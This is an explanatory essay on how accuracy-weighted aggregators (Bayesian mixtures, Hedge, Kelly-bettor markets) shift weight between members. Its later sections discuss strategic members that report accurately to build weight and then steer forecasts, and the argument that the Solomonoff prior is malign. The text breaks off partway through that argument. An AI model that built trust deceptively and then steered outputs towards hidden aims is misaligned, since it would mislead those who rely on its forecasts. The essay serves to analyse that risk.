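# Do accuracy-weighted belief aggregators end up controlled by their best strategic sub-predictors?

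## How an aggregator reweights its members and what it would mean to control it

A belief aggregator merges the forecasts of several members into one, giving more weight to members that have predicted well. The members can be people, computer programs or hypotheses. In a betting market, they are traders, each weighted by its share of the total wealth. In Bayesian statistics, they are hypotheses, each weighted by its current probability. Machine learning versions include algorithms that follow a pool of "experts", gating networks that divide inputs among specialised sub-networks, and boosting methods such as AdaBoost.

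The idea that accuracy should bring influence is old in economics. Blume and Easley's (2007) survey, *Market Competition and Selection*, quotes Paul Cootner, who argued in 1964 that traders who forecast stock prices better than average would "accumulate wealth and give their forecasts greater and greater weight", and so pull prices towards true values. Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, illustrate the same idea with a gambler who, tired of losing at the races, lets his friends bet for him and divides his money among them according to how well they are doing.

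The gambler's scheme assumes his friends want only to pick winners. Suppose one of them also has a stake in a particular horse. He bets as well as anyone for a season, and the gambler comes to trust him with most of the money. The exact rule for updating weights is the first thing that determines what the friend can then do with that trust, for how long, and how much standing he loses by doing it.

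### One round of reweighting

Two members, A and B, each start with weight 0.5. A gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.8 and B gives it 0.5, so the combined forecast is their weighted average, 0.65. If it rains, the aggregator multiplies each weight by the probability that member gave to rain, which yields 0.40 and 0.25, and then rescales the weights to sum to one. A's new weight is 0.40/0.65, or about 0.62, and B's is about 0.38. If it stays dry, the factors are 0.2 and 0.5, and A's weight falls to about 0.29. A's bolder forecast therefore loses it more weight on a dry day than it gains on a rainy one. If the real chance of rain were the combined 0.65, A's expected weight after the round would still be 0.5.

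Log loss measures these gains and losses on a scale that can be summed over time. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, in units called nats. On the rainy day A's log loss is 0.22, B's is 0.69 and the combined forecast's is 0.43. The loss ranges from zero, when the forecaster gave probability one to the event that occurred, to infinity, when the forecaster gave it probability zero.

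Relative entropy measures how much a wrong forecast costs on average. If outcome $s$ has true probability $q_s$ and the forecaster gives it $\alpha_s$, then

$$I_q(\alpha)=\sum_s q_s \ln\frac{q_s}{\alpha_s}$$

is the forecaster's average extra log loss per round, compared with someone who knows $q$. Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.7 every day. A, who always says 0.8, then pays 0.028 nats a round for the error, and B, who always says 0.5, pays 0.082. The gap of 0.054 nats is the average rate at which the logarithm of A's weight relative to B's grows. That is slow compared with luck. After 100 days B would still be ahead about one time in five, though after 1,000 days the chance is well under one in a hundred.

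Regret is the aggregator's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight, which here means the best single member. After the one rainy day it is 0.43 minus 0.22, or 0.21 nats. Regret is useful because, as *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) explains, it makes sense without any assumption about how the data arise. No algorithm can guarantee a small total loss on arbitrary data, but some can guarantee a total loss close to that of their best member.

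### Bayes, Hedge and the betting market

The rule in the rain example is Bayes' rule. Write $w_i$ for member $i$'s weight, $y$ for what happened and $p_i(y)$ for the probability that member $i$ gave to it. The new weight is

$$w_i'=\frac{w_i\,p_i(y)}{\sum_j w_j\,p_j(y)}.$$

The starting weights are the prior probabilities of the hypotheses, the new weights are the posterior probabilities, and the denominator is the probability that the combined forecast gave to $y$.

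Hedge, the algorithm that Freund and Schapire introduced for the gambler's problem, starts from losses instead of probabilities. After each round it multiplies every member's weight by $\beta^{\ell_i}$, where $\ell_i$ is the member's loss and $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1, and then it normalises. Later authors usually write $\beta$ as $e^{-\eta}$ and call $\eta$ the learning rate, so that

$$w_i'\propto w_i\,e^{-\eta \ell_i}.$$

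Under log loss, the factor becomes $e^{\eta \ln p_i(y)} = p_i(y)^\eta$, which is $p_i(y)$ when the learning rate is 1. In this case Hedge produces Bayesian posterior weights, as de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues point out in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (2013). *Jeffreys's law for general games of prediction* (2009) reports the same reduction under log loss for the Aggregating Algorithm, another method of combining expert advice.

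A higher learning rate makes a member's record count for more. In the rain example, a rate of 0.5 would raise A's weight only to 0.56, while a rate of 2 would raise it to 0.72. As the rate goes to infinity, Hedge becomes Follow-the-Leader, which puts all the weight on the member with the smallest total loss so far, so a single wet day would give A all of it. De Rooij and colleagues show that if two members take turns being wrong in the right order, Follow-the-Leader keeps putting all the weight on the one about to be wrong, and its regret over $T$ rounds reaches about $T/2$.

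Hedge and Bayes match in their weights but differ in other ways. Freund and Schapire's analysis needs losses between 0 and 1, whereas log loss has no upper limit. Their analysis also takes the aggregator's loss to be the average of its members' losses, as though it followed one member picked at random. A Bayesian mixture averages the forecasts first and takes the loss of the average. For the rainy day, the average of the two losses is 0.46 and the loss of the averaged forecast is 0.43. De Rooij and colleagues prove that, for a mixture of this kind, the loss of the averaged forecast is never higher than the average loss. The difference is large over many rounds. For general bounded losses, the worst-case regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, but the regret of the Bayesian mixture under log loss never exceeds the logarithm of the number of members.

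The same rule can be derived from betting. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, asked how a gambler with imperfect inside tips should bet if he can reinvest his winnings indefinitely. Staking everything on every tip maximises his expected capital but ruins him with probability one, since sooner or later a tip is wrong. Kelly's gambler instead maximises the long-run growth rate of his capital by splitting all of it across the possible outcomes in proportion to the probabilities he gives them. If his tips are right 80% of the time and the odds are even, he puts 80% of his money on the tip and 20% against it, for a net bet of 60%. Kelly found that when the house takes no cut, the gambler "ignores the posted odds in placing his bets". The growth rate depends on the logarithm of wealth, which Kelly used because logarithms add up over repeated bets and so the law of large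 numbers applies to them, not because of how the gambler values money.

Fill a market with gamblers of this sort and let their total wealth be one unit. Trader $i$, with wealth $w_i$, stakes $w_i\,p_i(y)$ on outcome $y$. The stakes on $y$ add up to

$$P(y)=\sum_i w_i\,p_i(y),$$

and this is also the market price of a ticket that pays one unit if $y$ occurs. The price is the wealth-weighted average of the traders' forecasts. If $y$ does occur, the people who backed it share the whole pot, so each unit staked on it returns $1/P(y)$ and trader $i$ ends the round with $w_i\,p_i(y)/P(y)$. That is Bayes' rule with wealth in place of probability.

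A and B each start with \$50. A bets \$40 on rain and \$10 on dry weather, and B bets \$25 on each. Rain receives \$65 of the \$100, so its price is 0.65. If it rains, A collects \$61.54 and B collects \$38.46, the same shares as before. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) derives the result for a more familiar market, in which traders keep some cash and take only one side of a bet. In that market, A stakes \$21.43 on rain, B stakes \$11.54 against it, and A still finishes with \$61.54 if it rains.

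Comparing two traders makes the price disappear. Both divide by the same $P(y)$, so

$$\frac{w_i'}{w_j'}=\frac{w_i}{w_j}\cdot\frac{p_i(y)}{p_j(y)}.$$

Each round multiplies the ratio of trader $i$'s wealth to trader $j$'s by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened. Nothing else affects this update, including other traders' beliefs. Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, use this property to connect wealth with regret. Taking logarithms and summing over rounds shows that, after any number of rounds, the log of the wealth ratio exactly equals its starting value plus $j$'s regret minus $i$'s regret. They measure regret against the fixed split of wealth that would have done best in hindsight. Even a trader who knows the true probabilities will usually fall short of this benchmark, but it is the same for both traders, so it cancels when one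 regret is subtracted from the other.

### What follows from the shared rule

Under the shared rule, a member that gives probability zero to something that then happens permanently loses all its weight, because every later update multiplies zero. A member that gave the event even a small positive probability keeps some weight and can recover through better forecasts.

It also gives the aggregator a strong guarantee. Let $L$ be the total log loss of the combined forecast, $L_i$ that of member $i$, and $w_i$ the member's starting weight. The update rule makes the member's final weight $w_i\,e^{L-L_i}$. A share of the total cannot exceed one, so

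$$L-L_i\le \ln\frac{1}{w_i}.$$

Beygelzimer and colleagues prove this bound for every sequence of forecasts and outcomes, including sequences that an adversary picks. With two members that start with equal weight, the combined forecast's total log loss exceeds the better member's by at most 0.69 nats over any number of rounds. With a thousand such members, the limit is 6.9 nats. If one member forecasts the true probabilities, the same bound applies to the combined forecast's expected total relative entropy from the truth.

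None of this requires the members to learn. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 Kelly bettors with equal starting wealth and fixed, randomly drawn beliefs about an event whose true probability was 0.5. Over 150 rounds, the price followed the observed frequency of the event very closely. After 15 rounds of one run, the event had happened ten times, and wealth was concentrated among traders who believed the probability was near two-thirds. The distribution of wealth matched the posterior that a single Bayesian would have computed from a uniform prior. Because the traders' beliefs were fixed, the price adjusted only through the movement of money between them. *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (Beuoy, 2026) applies this equivalence to forecasting models, such as those for elections or games in progress, by having them bet against one another and using each model's bankroll to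 measure its credibility.

The derivation assumes that each trader bets according to its beliefs and that each is a price taker, meaning it ignores any effect of its own bets on the price. Easley and colleagues note that both the economic and the computer-science literatures on these markets make the second assumption. That assumption is reasonable for a small trader in a crowd, but much less reasonable for a member that has gathered 62% or 95% of the weight, because the price is then mostly that member's own opinion.

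### Weight, swing and steering

Saying that a member "controls" an aggregator could mean that it holds most of the weight, which reflects its record. Economists' theorems on which traders survive in the long run concern control only in this sense.

Control could also mean that the member can swing the forecast. In a weighted average, the swing equals the member's weight times the change in its report. If A has weight 0.62 and lowers its forecast from 0.8 to 0.6, the combined forecast falls by about 0.12. A can move the combined forecast by at most 0.62, by changing its report from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Resnick and Sami's *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* describes online learning algorithms as methods that limit each participant's influence and adjust the limits over time.

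The wealthiest trader can have less swing than a poorer one. Many real gamblers bet only a fraction of what Kelly's formula recommends, and Beygelzimer and colleagues show that the price then weights each trader's belief by wealth times that fraction. Suppose a trader with 90% of the wealth bets a tenth of the Kelly amount, and a trader with the other 10% bets the full amount. The rich trader's belief gets 47% of the weight in the price, and the poor trader's gets 53%.

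A member steers the aggregator if it can keep moving the combined forecast towards its own ends, even though it loses some accuracy by doing so. A single large swing is not enough if the member loses the weight that made it possible. Suppose A correctly believes the chance of rain is 0.7 but reports 0.9 every day because it wants people to stay at home. With each report it loses 0.15 nats on average relative to a twin that reports honestly. After 20 days, its weight relative to the twin's will typically have shrunk by a factor of about twenty. Whether steering can last therefore depends on how much distortion the member wants, how much accuracy it has to spare, and who else is in the pool.

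This needs a distinction between belief and report, which the three update rules lack. *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (Mortazavi, Lin and Mehta, 2024) defines it formally. In its model, each member has a private belief about the outcome and chooses a report, which may differ from that belief. An honest member always reports its belief, while a strategic member chooses its report to serve some other aim, which in this model is its expected weight in the next round. The paper calls a weighting rule truthful, or incentive-compatible, if a member always does best by reporting its belief, whatever the others report. The model doesn't cover members that want some outcome in the world, such as A, which wants empty streets, and a rule that is truthful for members seeking weight need not be truthful for them.

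The distinction also changes the value of a regret guarantee. The bound of $\ln(1/w_i)$ is relative to the members' reports, so if every member shades its report in the same direction, the aggregator can match the best report and still forecast far worse than any member privately could. Mortazavi and colleagues therefore use belief regret, which compares the aggregator with the member whose beliefs are most accurate.

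The sense of control that matters for the question about strategic members is steering, and a member can hold most of the weight without steering. The hypothesis that it rains on 70% of days may come to hold nearly all the weight in a Bayesian mixture, but it has no goals to steer the forecast towards. An honest human forecaster with the same weight could swing the forecast far towards their own ends, but does not. In both cases the combined forecast becomes good.

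A member's weight is not evidence of its honesty either. Blume and Easley open their survey with the economist Armen Alchian's 1950 remark that it does not matter for a firm's survival "through what process of reasoning or motivation" it came to succeed. Motives are likewise not an input to any of the three update rules, which use only the reported probabilities and the outcome. A strategic member that reports accurately for a thousand rounds, while waiting for one in which it has something to gain, therefore earns exactly the weight that an honest member would have earned with the same reports.

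## Which members keep their weight and which take all of it

Economists have studied for decades what happens to a pool of forecasters when the more accurate ones gain wealth. They start from the market selection hypothesis, which holds that competition moves wealth towards the people who forecast best until their beliefs set the prices. It began as an argument about firms. Alchian wrote in 1950 that a firm needs only to outdo its actual rivals to survive, and Blume and Easley quote his comparison with a race, in which "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf". Milton Friedman went further in 1953, arguing that businesses that happen to act like profit maximisers prosper while the rest shrink, so economists may assume that firms maximise profits. In the 1960s Cootner and Eugene Fama applied the argument to investors.

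Friedman's conclusion requires at least one competitor to be right from the start. Alchian predicts only that the least bad competitor will take over, so his argument also applies to a pool in which nobody is right.

### Three members with fixed forecasts

Suppose it rains on 70% of days, each day independently. Three members start with equal weight and always forecast 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 respectively. Their relative entropies are 0, 0.022 and 0.082 nats per day. After 200 days, the member at 0.7 typically leads the member at 0.6 by 4.32 nats, or odds of about 75 to 1, and the member at 0.5 by about 14 million to 1. It then has nearly 99% of the total weight.

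Luck still matters over 200 days. The odds are 75 to 1 if it rains on 140 of them. If it rains on only 130, the members at 0.7 and 0.6 are almost level. The member at 0.6 is ahead in about 7% of runs. In roughly two-thirds of runs, the odds in favour of the member at 0.7 fall between 4 to 1 and 1,300 to 1.

Without the member at 0.7, the member at 0.6 is the closest to the truth, so its weight tends to one and the combined forecast settles at 0.6. The weight goes to the most accurate member available, even if that member is inaccurate, just as the fastest runner in Alchian's race wins even if everyone loafs.

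With just two members, at 0.6 and 0.8, the update rule makes the combined forecast worse. Equal weights give a forecast of 0.7 on the first day, which is exactly right. But the relative entropy of 0.8 is 0.028 nats, slightly more than the 0.022 of 0.6, so the rule gradually moves all the weight to the member at 0.6. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* describes the same effect in markets, where selecting the most accurate agent removes any accuracy that balancing opposite biases could have provided.

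### Saving, spending and the survival index

Unlike hypotheses in a mixture, traders choose how much of their wealth to spend and how boldly to bet the rest. The first theorems on market selection depended on these choices. Blume and Easley showed in 1992 that if all traders save at the same rate, those who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, as Kelly's gambler does, eventually hold everything. If nobody bets that way, the most accurate trader need not win. Suppose a cautious trader knows that the chance of rain is 0.7 but puts only 60% of its money on rain and 40% against. Another trader wrongly believes the chance is 0.65 and bets 65% to 35%, as Kelly recommends for that belief. If the odds are even and both reinvest everything, the mistaken trader's wealth grows faster, by about 0.016 nats a round.

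Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, let traders choose how much to save and found that, among traders with the same discount factor, those who predict accurately prosper and those who do not are driven out. The discount factor, $\beta$, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a trader values consumption in the next period compared with consumption now, so patient traders have a high one. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the result to any economy whose allocation is Pareto optimal, meaning that no trader could be made better off without making another worse off. If total wealth in such an economy stays within fixed bounds, survival depends only on traders' discount factors and beliefs, not on their attitudes to risk.

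For independent draws from a fixed distribution $q$, Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, state the condition as a survival index. If trader $i$ has discount factor $\beta_i$ and belief $\alpha_i$, the index is

$$s_i=\ln\beta_i-I_q(\alpha_i).$$

Any trader whose index is lower than somebody else's vanishes.

Patience can therefore make up for error. For example, one trader might know that the chance of rain is 0.7 and have a discount factor of 0.95, while another believes the chance is 0.6 and has a discount factor of 0.98. Their indices are −0.051 and −0.042. The mistaken trader has the higher index and ends up with all the wealth, so the price of a bet on rain converges to 0.6. This can't happen in a Bayesian mixture, because its members can't spend their weight. They all in effect have the same discount factor, so only relative entropy matters.

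Two traders with fixed beliefs show why attitudes to risk do not matter. One will always put the chance of rain at 0.7, and the other at 0.6. The first is therefore certain that it will rain on 70% of days in the long run, and the second is certain of 60%. Each gives probability zero to practically every infinite history that the other considers possible, so however cautious it is, it will sell everything it would have owned in those histories in exchange for more in its own. Only one of them can be right about the long-run frequency, and the other has already sold its claims on the histories with that frequency.

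### Markets with missing bets

That argument depends on complete markets, in which traders can bet for or against every possible outcome. If some bets are unavailable, a trader who knows the truth may have no way to profit from a rival's mistake.

In an example by Blume and Easley, two traders buy the only available asset every period from a third. One buyer knows that each unit invested will return 2, and the other wrongly expects 3. They have the same discount factor and attitude to risk. The optimist saves more because it expects a better return, so its share of wealth grows despite its error. The informed buyer's share of the two buyers' wealth is $1/(1+1.5^{\,t-1})$ in period $t$, which starts at a half and falls to under 2% ten periods later. The informed buyer cannot bet against the optimist because nobody sells an asset that pays only if the return is 2. Blume and Easley call the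 example contrived, but they report a more elaborate version in which adding the missing asset makes the optimist vanish instead.

A Bayesian mixture is complete because every member gives a probability to every outcome, and the update scores each member on the outcome that occurs. The failure can occur in aggregators whose members can take only certain positions or can choose how much of their weight to risk.

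### Regret as the test of survival

The members so far have had fixed beliefs. Easley and colleagues study traders who learn, each in a different way. The log of two traders' wealth ratio equals the difference between their regrets plus a constant, so a trader survives if and only if its regret never exceeds any rival's by more than a fixed amount. If its regret exceeds some rival's by an amount that grows without limit, it vanishes.

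This is far more demanding than the usual standard in computer science, which is that a learner be "no-regret". That means its total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average regret per round tends to zero. Good algorithms for this market guarantee regret that grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, which is excellent by the usual standard but may not be enough in a market.

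The toughest rival is a trader who knows the true probabilities. Easley and colleagues calculate that its expected regret against the best fixed bet in hindsight is about $(S-1)/2$ nats, where $S$ is the number of possible outcomes. With two outcomes, that is about half a nat over any long run of rounds.

A Bayesian can keep up with this trader if its prior covers a finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth. By the usual bound on a mixture's extra log loss, a Bayesian that gives the true hypothesis a prior probability of one third has regret at most $\ln 3$, or 1.10 nats, higher than the trader's.

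A learner with logarithmic regret falls behind a trader with constant regret. If the learner's regret grows as $\tfrac12\ln T$, its wealth relative to the trader's shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so each hundredfold increase in the number of rounds cuts its relative wealth by a factor of ten. A Bayesian's regret grows at this rate if it spreads its prior over every possible chance of rain between 0 and 1 instead of over a short list. It will learn the true chance, but its share of the wealth still shrinks to zero if a rival started with a short list that included the truth.

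Blume and Easley find a similar penalty for extra parameters. Suppose one Bayesian estimates a single chance of rain, and another allows the chance to depend on whether it rained the day before, which takes two parameters. If rain doesn't depend on the previous day's weather, both forecasts converge to the truth. The second Bayesian's weight still goes to zero, because it used some of its evidence to learn that yesterday's weather is irrelevant. Massari (2019), in *Market selection in large economies*, notes that Sandroni's measure of accuracy, an average over rounds, is too coarse to detect gaps this small, and that Blume and Easley's measure can be wrong about them. He had discussed the second problem in his 2013 *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*.

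### Small errors in the prior or the update

The Bayesian has an advantage only if the truth is among its hypotheses. Otherwise, it converges to the single hypothesis closest to the truth in relative entropy, even if a mixture of its hypotheses would be closer. That hypothesis's error recurs in every round, so the Bayesian's regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Easley and colleagues prove that the Bayesian's share then falls to zero against any no-regret learner.

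The Bayesian's share of the wealth can take a long time to vanish if its error is small. Let $\varepsilon$ be the distance between the Bayesian's best hypothesis and the truth. When there are only two outcomes, this is the difference between the two probabilities, so a belief of 0.6 when the truth is 0.7 has an error of 0.1. The error adds at least $2\varepsilon^2$ nats a round to the Bayesian's regret relative to a trader who knows the truth. Easley and colleagues estimate how long the Bayesian can expect to hold more than half the wealth by finding the round in which this accumulated regret equals the rival's regret relative to the same trader. The table shows their general bounds, up to a constant factor, and the round in which the two regrets are equal for two sizes of error.

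| Rival's learning cost after $T$ rounds | General bound | Rounds if $\varepsilon=0.1$ | Rounds if $\varepsilon=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, here $\ln 3$ | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | 55 | 5,500 |
| $\ln T$ | $1/\varepsilon^3$ | 280 | 54,500 |
| $\sqrt{T}$ | $1/\varepsilon^4$ | 2,500 | 25 million |

The bound for a rival with logarithmic regret is loose. Cutting the error tenfold multiplies the exact solution by about 190, much less than the factor of 1,000 implied by $1/\varepsilon^3$. Even so, a member that is wrong by one percentage point can keep most of the weight for thousands of rounds against a good rival, and for millions against a slow learner.

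Errors in updating can also make a member lose all its weight. Easley and colleagues consider a Bayesian that has the truth on its list but updates with random errors. In each round it gives the new observation slightly too much or too little weight relative to its accumulated evidence, by a proportion $\eta$ and with equal chances. The errors average out to zero, but they still shrink the old evidence, because one error of each kind multiplies it by $(1-\eta)(1+\eta)=1-\eta^2$. If $\eta$ is 0.1, old evidence typically loses half its force every 140 rounds or so. The learner therefore never becomes certain and keeps reacting to recent chance events. For any $\eta$ above zero, its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so its weight goes to zero against any rival that converges to the truth.

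In their main simulation, the true chance of the first of two outcomes was 0.7. A Bayesian with hypotheses of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3 competed for a million rounds against a no-regret learner that chose among 0.7, 0.9 and 0.3. The learner used UCB (upper confidence bound), an algorithm that favours options with good records but keeps trying those whose value is still uncertain. Both started with the same wealth. During the first 10,000 rounds, the Bayesian held at least half the wealth about half the time. In the second half of the run, the no-regret learner held almost all the wealth almost all the time. In another simulation, both lists included the true chance, and the result reversed, with the Bayesian driving out the UCB learner.

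### When no single member wins

A member takes all the weight only if its lead in accuracy over the others keeps growing. If two members always make the same forecasts, the ratio of their weights never changes. So one honest member whose forecasts always match a strategic member's keeps its initial share of their combined weight, which prevents the strategic member from taking over.

Two learners can also split the wealth permanently. Easley and colleagues simulated two Bayesians that both had the truth on their lists, one among three hypotheses and the other among four. Each gave its hypotheses equal prior probability, so the first gave the truth a prior of 1/3 and the second gave it 1/4. Neither drove out the other. In the limit, the first holds about 57% of their wealth and the second about 43%, a ratio of 4 to 3.

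Members can also be equally wrong. Suppose a coin is fair, and one member always gives heads 0.6 while the other gives it 0.4. Each head raises the log of the ratio of the first member's weight to the second's by 0.41 nats, and each tail lowers it by the same amount. The log ratio is a random walk with no drift, and its typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of tosses. After 10,000 tosses, one of the two has more than 99% of the weight in about 91% of runs, but neither keeps the lead permanently. The combined forecast is close to 0.4 or 0.6 nearly all the time and passes through the correct value, 0.5, only when it crosses from one to the other.

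Blume and Easley count both members as survivors because each one's share keeps returning to high levels. Under Easley and colleagues' stricter definition, a survivor's share must stay above some fixed level, so these two neither survive nor vanish. *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows that with four or more possible outcomes, a trader can tie for the highest survival index and still vanish if its beliefs lie in the middle of the survivors' beliefs. Such a trader does well only while the random walk is near its starting point, and a random walk in three or more dimensions eventually leaves that region for good. The trader that vanishes may be the one with correct beliefs, if its impatience lowers its index to a tie with its mistaken rivals.

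### Luck in large pools

J. Bradford De Long and three co-authors argued in 1991 that overconfident traders can survive as a group because, although most lose their money, a lucky minority grows rich fast enough to raise the group's share of wealth. Blume and Easley reply with a model in which each trader bets on a separate coin. Half of the traders know the odds, and the other half share a mistaken belief. Each mistaken trader's share tends to zero, so for any finite number of traders the group's share does too. One gets the opposite result only by making the number of traders infinite before letting time pass.

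An infinite pool can behave differently if its members disagree enough. Massari illustrates the idea with a fair coin tossed $t$ times and $2^t$ traders (about a million for twenty tosses), each certain of a different sequence. One of them will always have predicted every toss correctly.

His main example uses an urn that starts with one red ball and one white ball. In each period someone draws a ball, then returns it along with another of the same colour. Skilled traders see the urn before every draw and know the exact odds. Unskilled traders never look, and each has a fixed belief about the chance of red. Together, their beliefs cover every value from 0 to 1. Over time the share of red balls settles at an unpredictable level, which matches the belief one unskilled trader has held from the start.

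The skilled traders can lose everything as a group, even though each of them is right and every unskilled trader is wrong. If the unskilled traders' beliefs are spread evenly, their average gives each sequence of draws exactly the probability that the urn gives it, so the two groups are equally accurate. The outcome then depends on how much each group saves. Each unskilled trader thinks the market is badly mispriced, and if relative risk aversion, a measure of how strongly traders dislike risk, is below 1, this leads the unskilled group to save more. At a value of 0.5, the skilled group's consumption relative to the unskilled group's falls roughly with the square root of the number of draws. Prices still become accurate. As the urn fills, each new ball changes the odds less, so the fixed belief of the unskilled trader who happened to guess the odds becomes as good as knowing what is in the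 urn.

Logarithmic utility, where relative risk aversion is 1, is the case closest to a Bayesian mixture. In that case the extra saving disappears and the two groups keep their shares. Lucky unskilled members don't displace skilled ones in such a mixture, but within the unskilled half, weight still concentrates around the belief that happened to be right.

### Price impact without wealth

A trader can lose nearly all its wealth and still influence prices. In *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders*, Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2004) give an example with one risky asset that will pay between 0 and 1, with high payoffs more likely than low ones. When all traders have logarithmic utility, the asset's price is 0.5, measured against a riskless bond. They then add a trader whose wealth is less than a small number $\delta$, and who buys nearly all the consumption available if the asset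 pays less than $\delta$. As $\delta$ shrinks towards zero, so does this trader's wealth, but the asset's price falls to about 0.25.

The newcomer can do this because it bets on states that are very unlikely and very bad. Consumption is scarce in those states, so the other traders value every remaining unit highly, and a small purchase of claims on those states changes their price a lot. In a second model, set over time, a trader with logarithmic utility is permanently too pessimistic about the asset and always vanishes in the long run. Kogan and colleagues prove that, over a long stretch of the model's horizon, the pessimist's share of the wealth is almost certainly negligible while the asset trades at a small fraction of the price it would have without the pessimist.

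An ordinary weighted average limits this effect but doesn't remove it. A member with a weight of 0.001 can't move the combined forecast by more than 0.001. But suppose the other members give some disaster a probability of one in a million and this member gives it 0.5. The combined forecast is then about 0.0005, 500 times the others' estimate. Anyone who buys insurance or shuts down a plant because of that forecast may be responding almost entirely to a member with a thousandth of the weight.

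How far the market result generalizes depends on what counts as an effect on prices. In *Market Selection*, Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2009) use a stricter definition, based on the prices of claims on single states over finite intervals, and let traders consume over time. In this setting, if traders have constant relative risk aversion, as in the earlier model by Kogan, Ross and colleagues, inaccurate traders have no lasting effect on prices. More generally, they find that inaccurate traders lose their wealth and influence if total wealth or relative risk aversion is bounded, and that the result can't be extended much beyond these cases.

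### What the theorems assume

The basic theorems assume that nature draws the outcome, such as rain or sunshine, from a distribution that no trader, bet or price can change, so they don't cover members that can change the outcome. They also assume that every trader takes prices as given, however much of the wealth it holds.

The simplest versions also require that the world stay the same. In the example with members at 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, suppose the chance of rain drops from 0.7 to 0.5 after 200 days. On average, the member at 0.6 overtakes the one at 0.7 about 65 days after the drop. The member at 0.5, which is now exactly right, takes the lead only after about 595 days. Easley and colleagues show that one such shift can leave a Bayesian with regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds, though a modified update that stops weights from shrinking too far can shorten the delay.

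The pool is also closed, so no new members join and nobody replaces a member's losses. Friedman himself made an exception for businesses that survive on outside money. The theorems also describe long-run behavior, which may take many rounds to appear. A member vanishes if its weight tends to zero, but it can still have most of the weight for the first 5,000 rounds or the first 25 million.

Finally, the standard models give traders no stake in the outcome apart from their bets and existing income. This assumption matters less than it may seem. Kogan and colleagues (2004) point out that a trader with wrong beliefs is equivalent to one that has correct beliefs but values consumption more in some states than in others. So if a member knows the chance of rain is 0.7 but always bets as if it were 0.8, because it cares more about what happens on wet days, it loses weight exactly as fast as a member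 that believes the chance is 0.8.

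## Why an accurate member might have aims of its own

Suppose two members, C and D, give identical forecasts every day. C always reports what it believes. D does the same for now, but only because it wants weight to use later. Under the shared update rule, the ratio of their weights after $T$ rounds with outcomes $y_1,\dots,y_T$ is

$$\frac{w_C(T)}{w_D(T)}=\frac{w_C(0)}{w_D(0)}\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{p_C(y_t)}{p_D(y_t)}=\frac{w_C(0)}{w_D(0)}.$$

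While the reports match, every factor in the product is 1, so the ratio of the weights stays constant and weighting by accuracy neither favours hidden aims nor removes them. This holds for a Bayesian mixture, a market of Kelly bettors and Hedge at any learning rate.

Among equally accurate members, the strategic members' final share of the weight depends on their starting share. If ten such members start with equal weight, everyone else loses theirs, and one of the ten is strategic, that member ends up with 10% of the weight. Many strategic members can also add up to a large share even if each starts with little. A thousand of them, each with a thousandth of an honest member's weight, together have as much weight as that honest member.

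Whether strategic members end up with most of the weight also depends on whether having aims makes them better forecasters, and a tiny effect is enough. Suppose they start with 10% of the weight and beat the honest members by 0.014 nats a round, which is about the gain from giving the actual outcome a probability of 0.71 instead of 0.70. After 200 rounds, they typically hold about 65% of the weight. If they do worse than the honest members by the same amount, they hold less than 1%.

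Both questions depend on which predictors are in the pool. Researchers have debated them most for a hypothetical aggregator whose pool contains every possible computer program.

### A mixture of every program

Ray Solomonoff proposed this aggregator, now called the Solomonoff or universal mixture, in the 1960s as an ideal way to learn from data. Its members are programs that print strings of bits, and shorter programs start with more weight. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives the probability of a string $x$ as

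$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

Here $U$ is a universal computer, $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$ in bits, and the sum covers every program whose output begins with $x$. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. The forecast probability that the next bit is 1 is $M(x1)$, the probability of $x$ followed by a 1, divided by $M(x)$. No computer can calculate $M$ exactly, because that would require determining what every program eventually prints, but a computer can approximate it more and more closely.

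*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses a Bayesian mixture whose members are probability distributions instead of programs with fixed outputs. If the data come from any computable distribution, the mixture's forecasts are guaranteed to become accurate after enough observations. A member with a 1,000-bit description starts with a weight of about $2^{-1000}$, so the mixture's total log loss can exceed that member's by at most about 693 nats, however many observations there are.

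In the version with fixed outputs, the result about identical reports applies to every program that remains in the mixture. A program that prints one wrong bit loses all its weight, and the remaining programs keep their starting ratios. A program ten bits shorter than another has 1,024 times its weight as long as both match the data. The share of the mixture that belongs to strategic members therefore depends on how long the shortest strategic programs are compared with the shortest honest ones.

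### Creatures inside a program

A short program is unlikely to have aims in any ordinary sense, but it can simulate a world whose inhabitants do. In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *What Does the Universal Prior Actually Look Like?* that such inhabitants might gain control of the mixture. Xu (2020) developed the argument in more detail in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. People have disputed each of its several premises.

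The argument starts from the claim that very short programs can produce intelligent life. Xu's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple fixed rules. He guesses that the program would need 4 bytes for the rules, 8 for a starting pattern that eventually gives rise to intelligence, and 2 for a way of reading bits from the grid. He estimates the total at roughly 16 bytes, with a range of 10 to 1,000.

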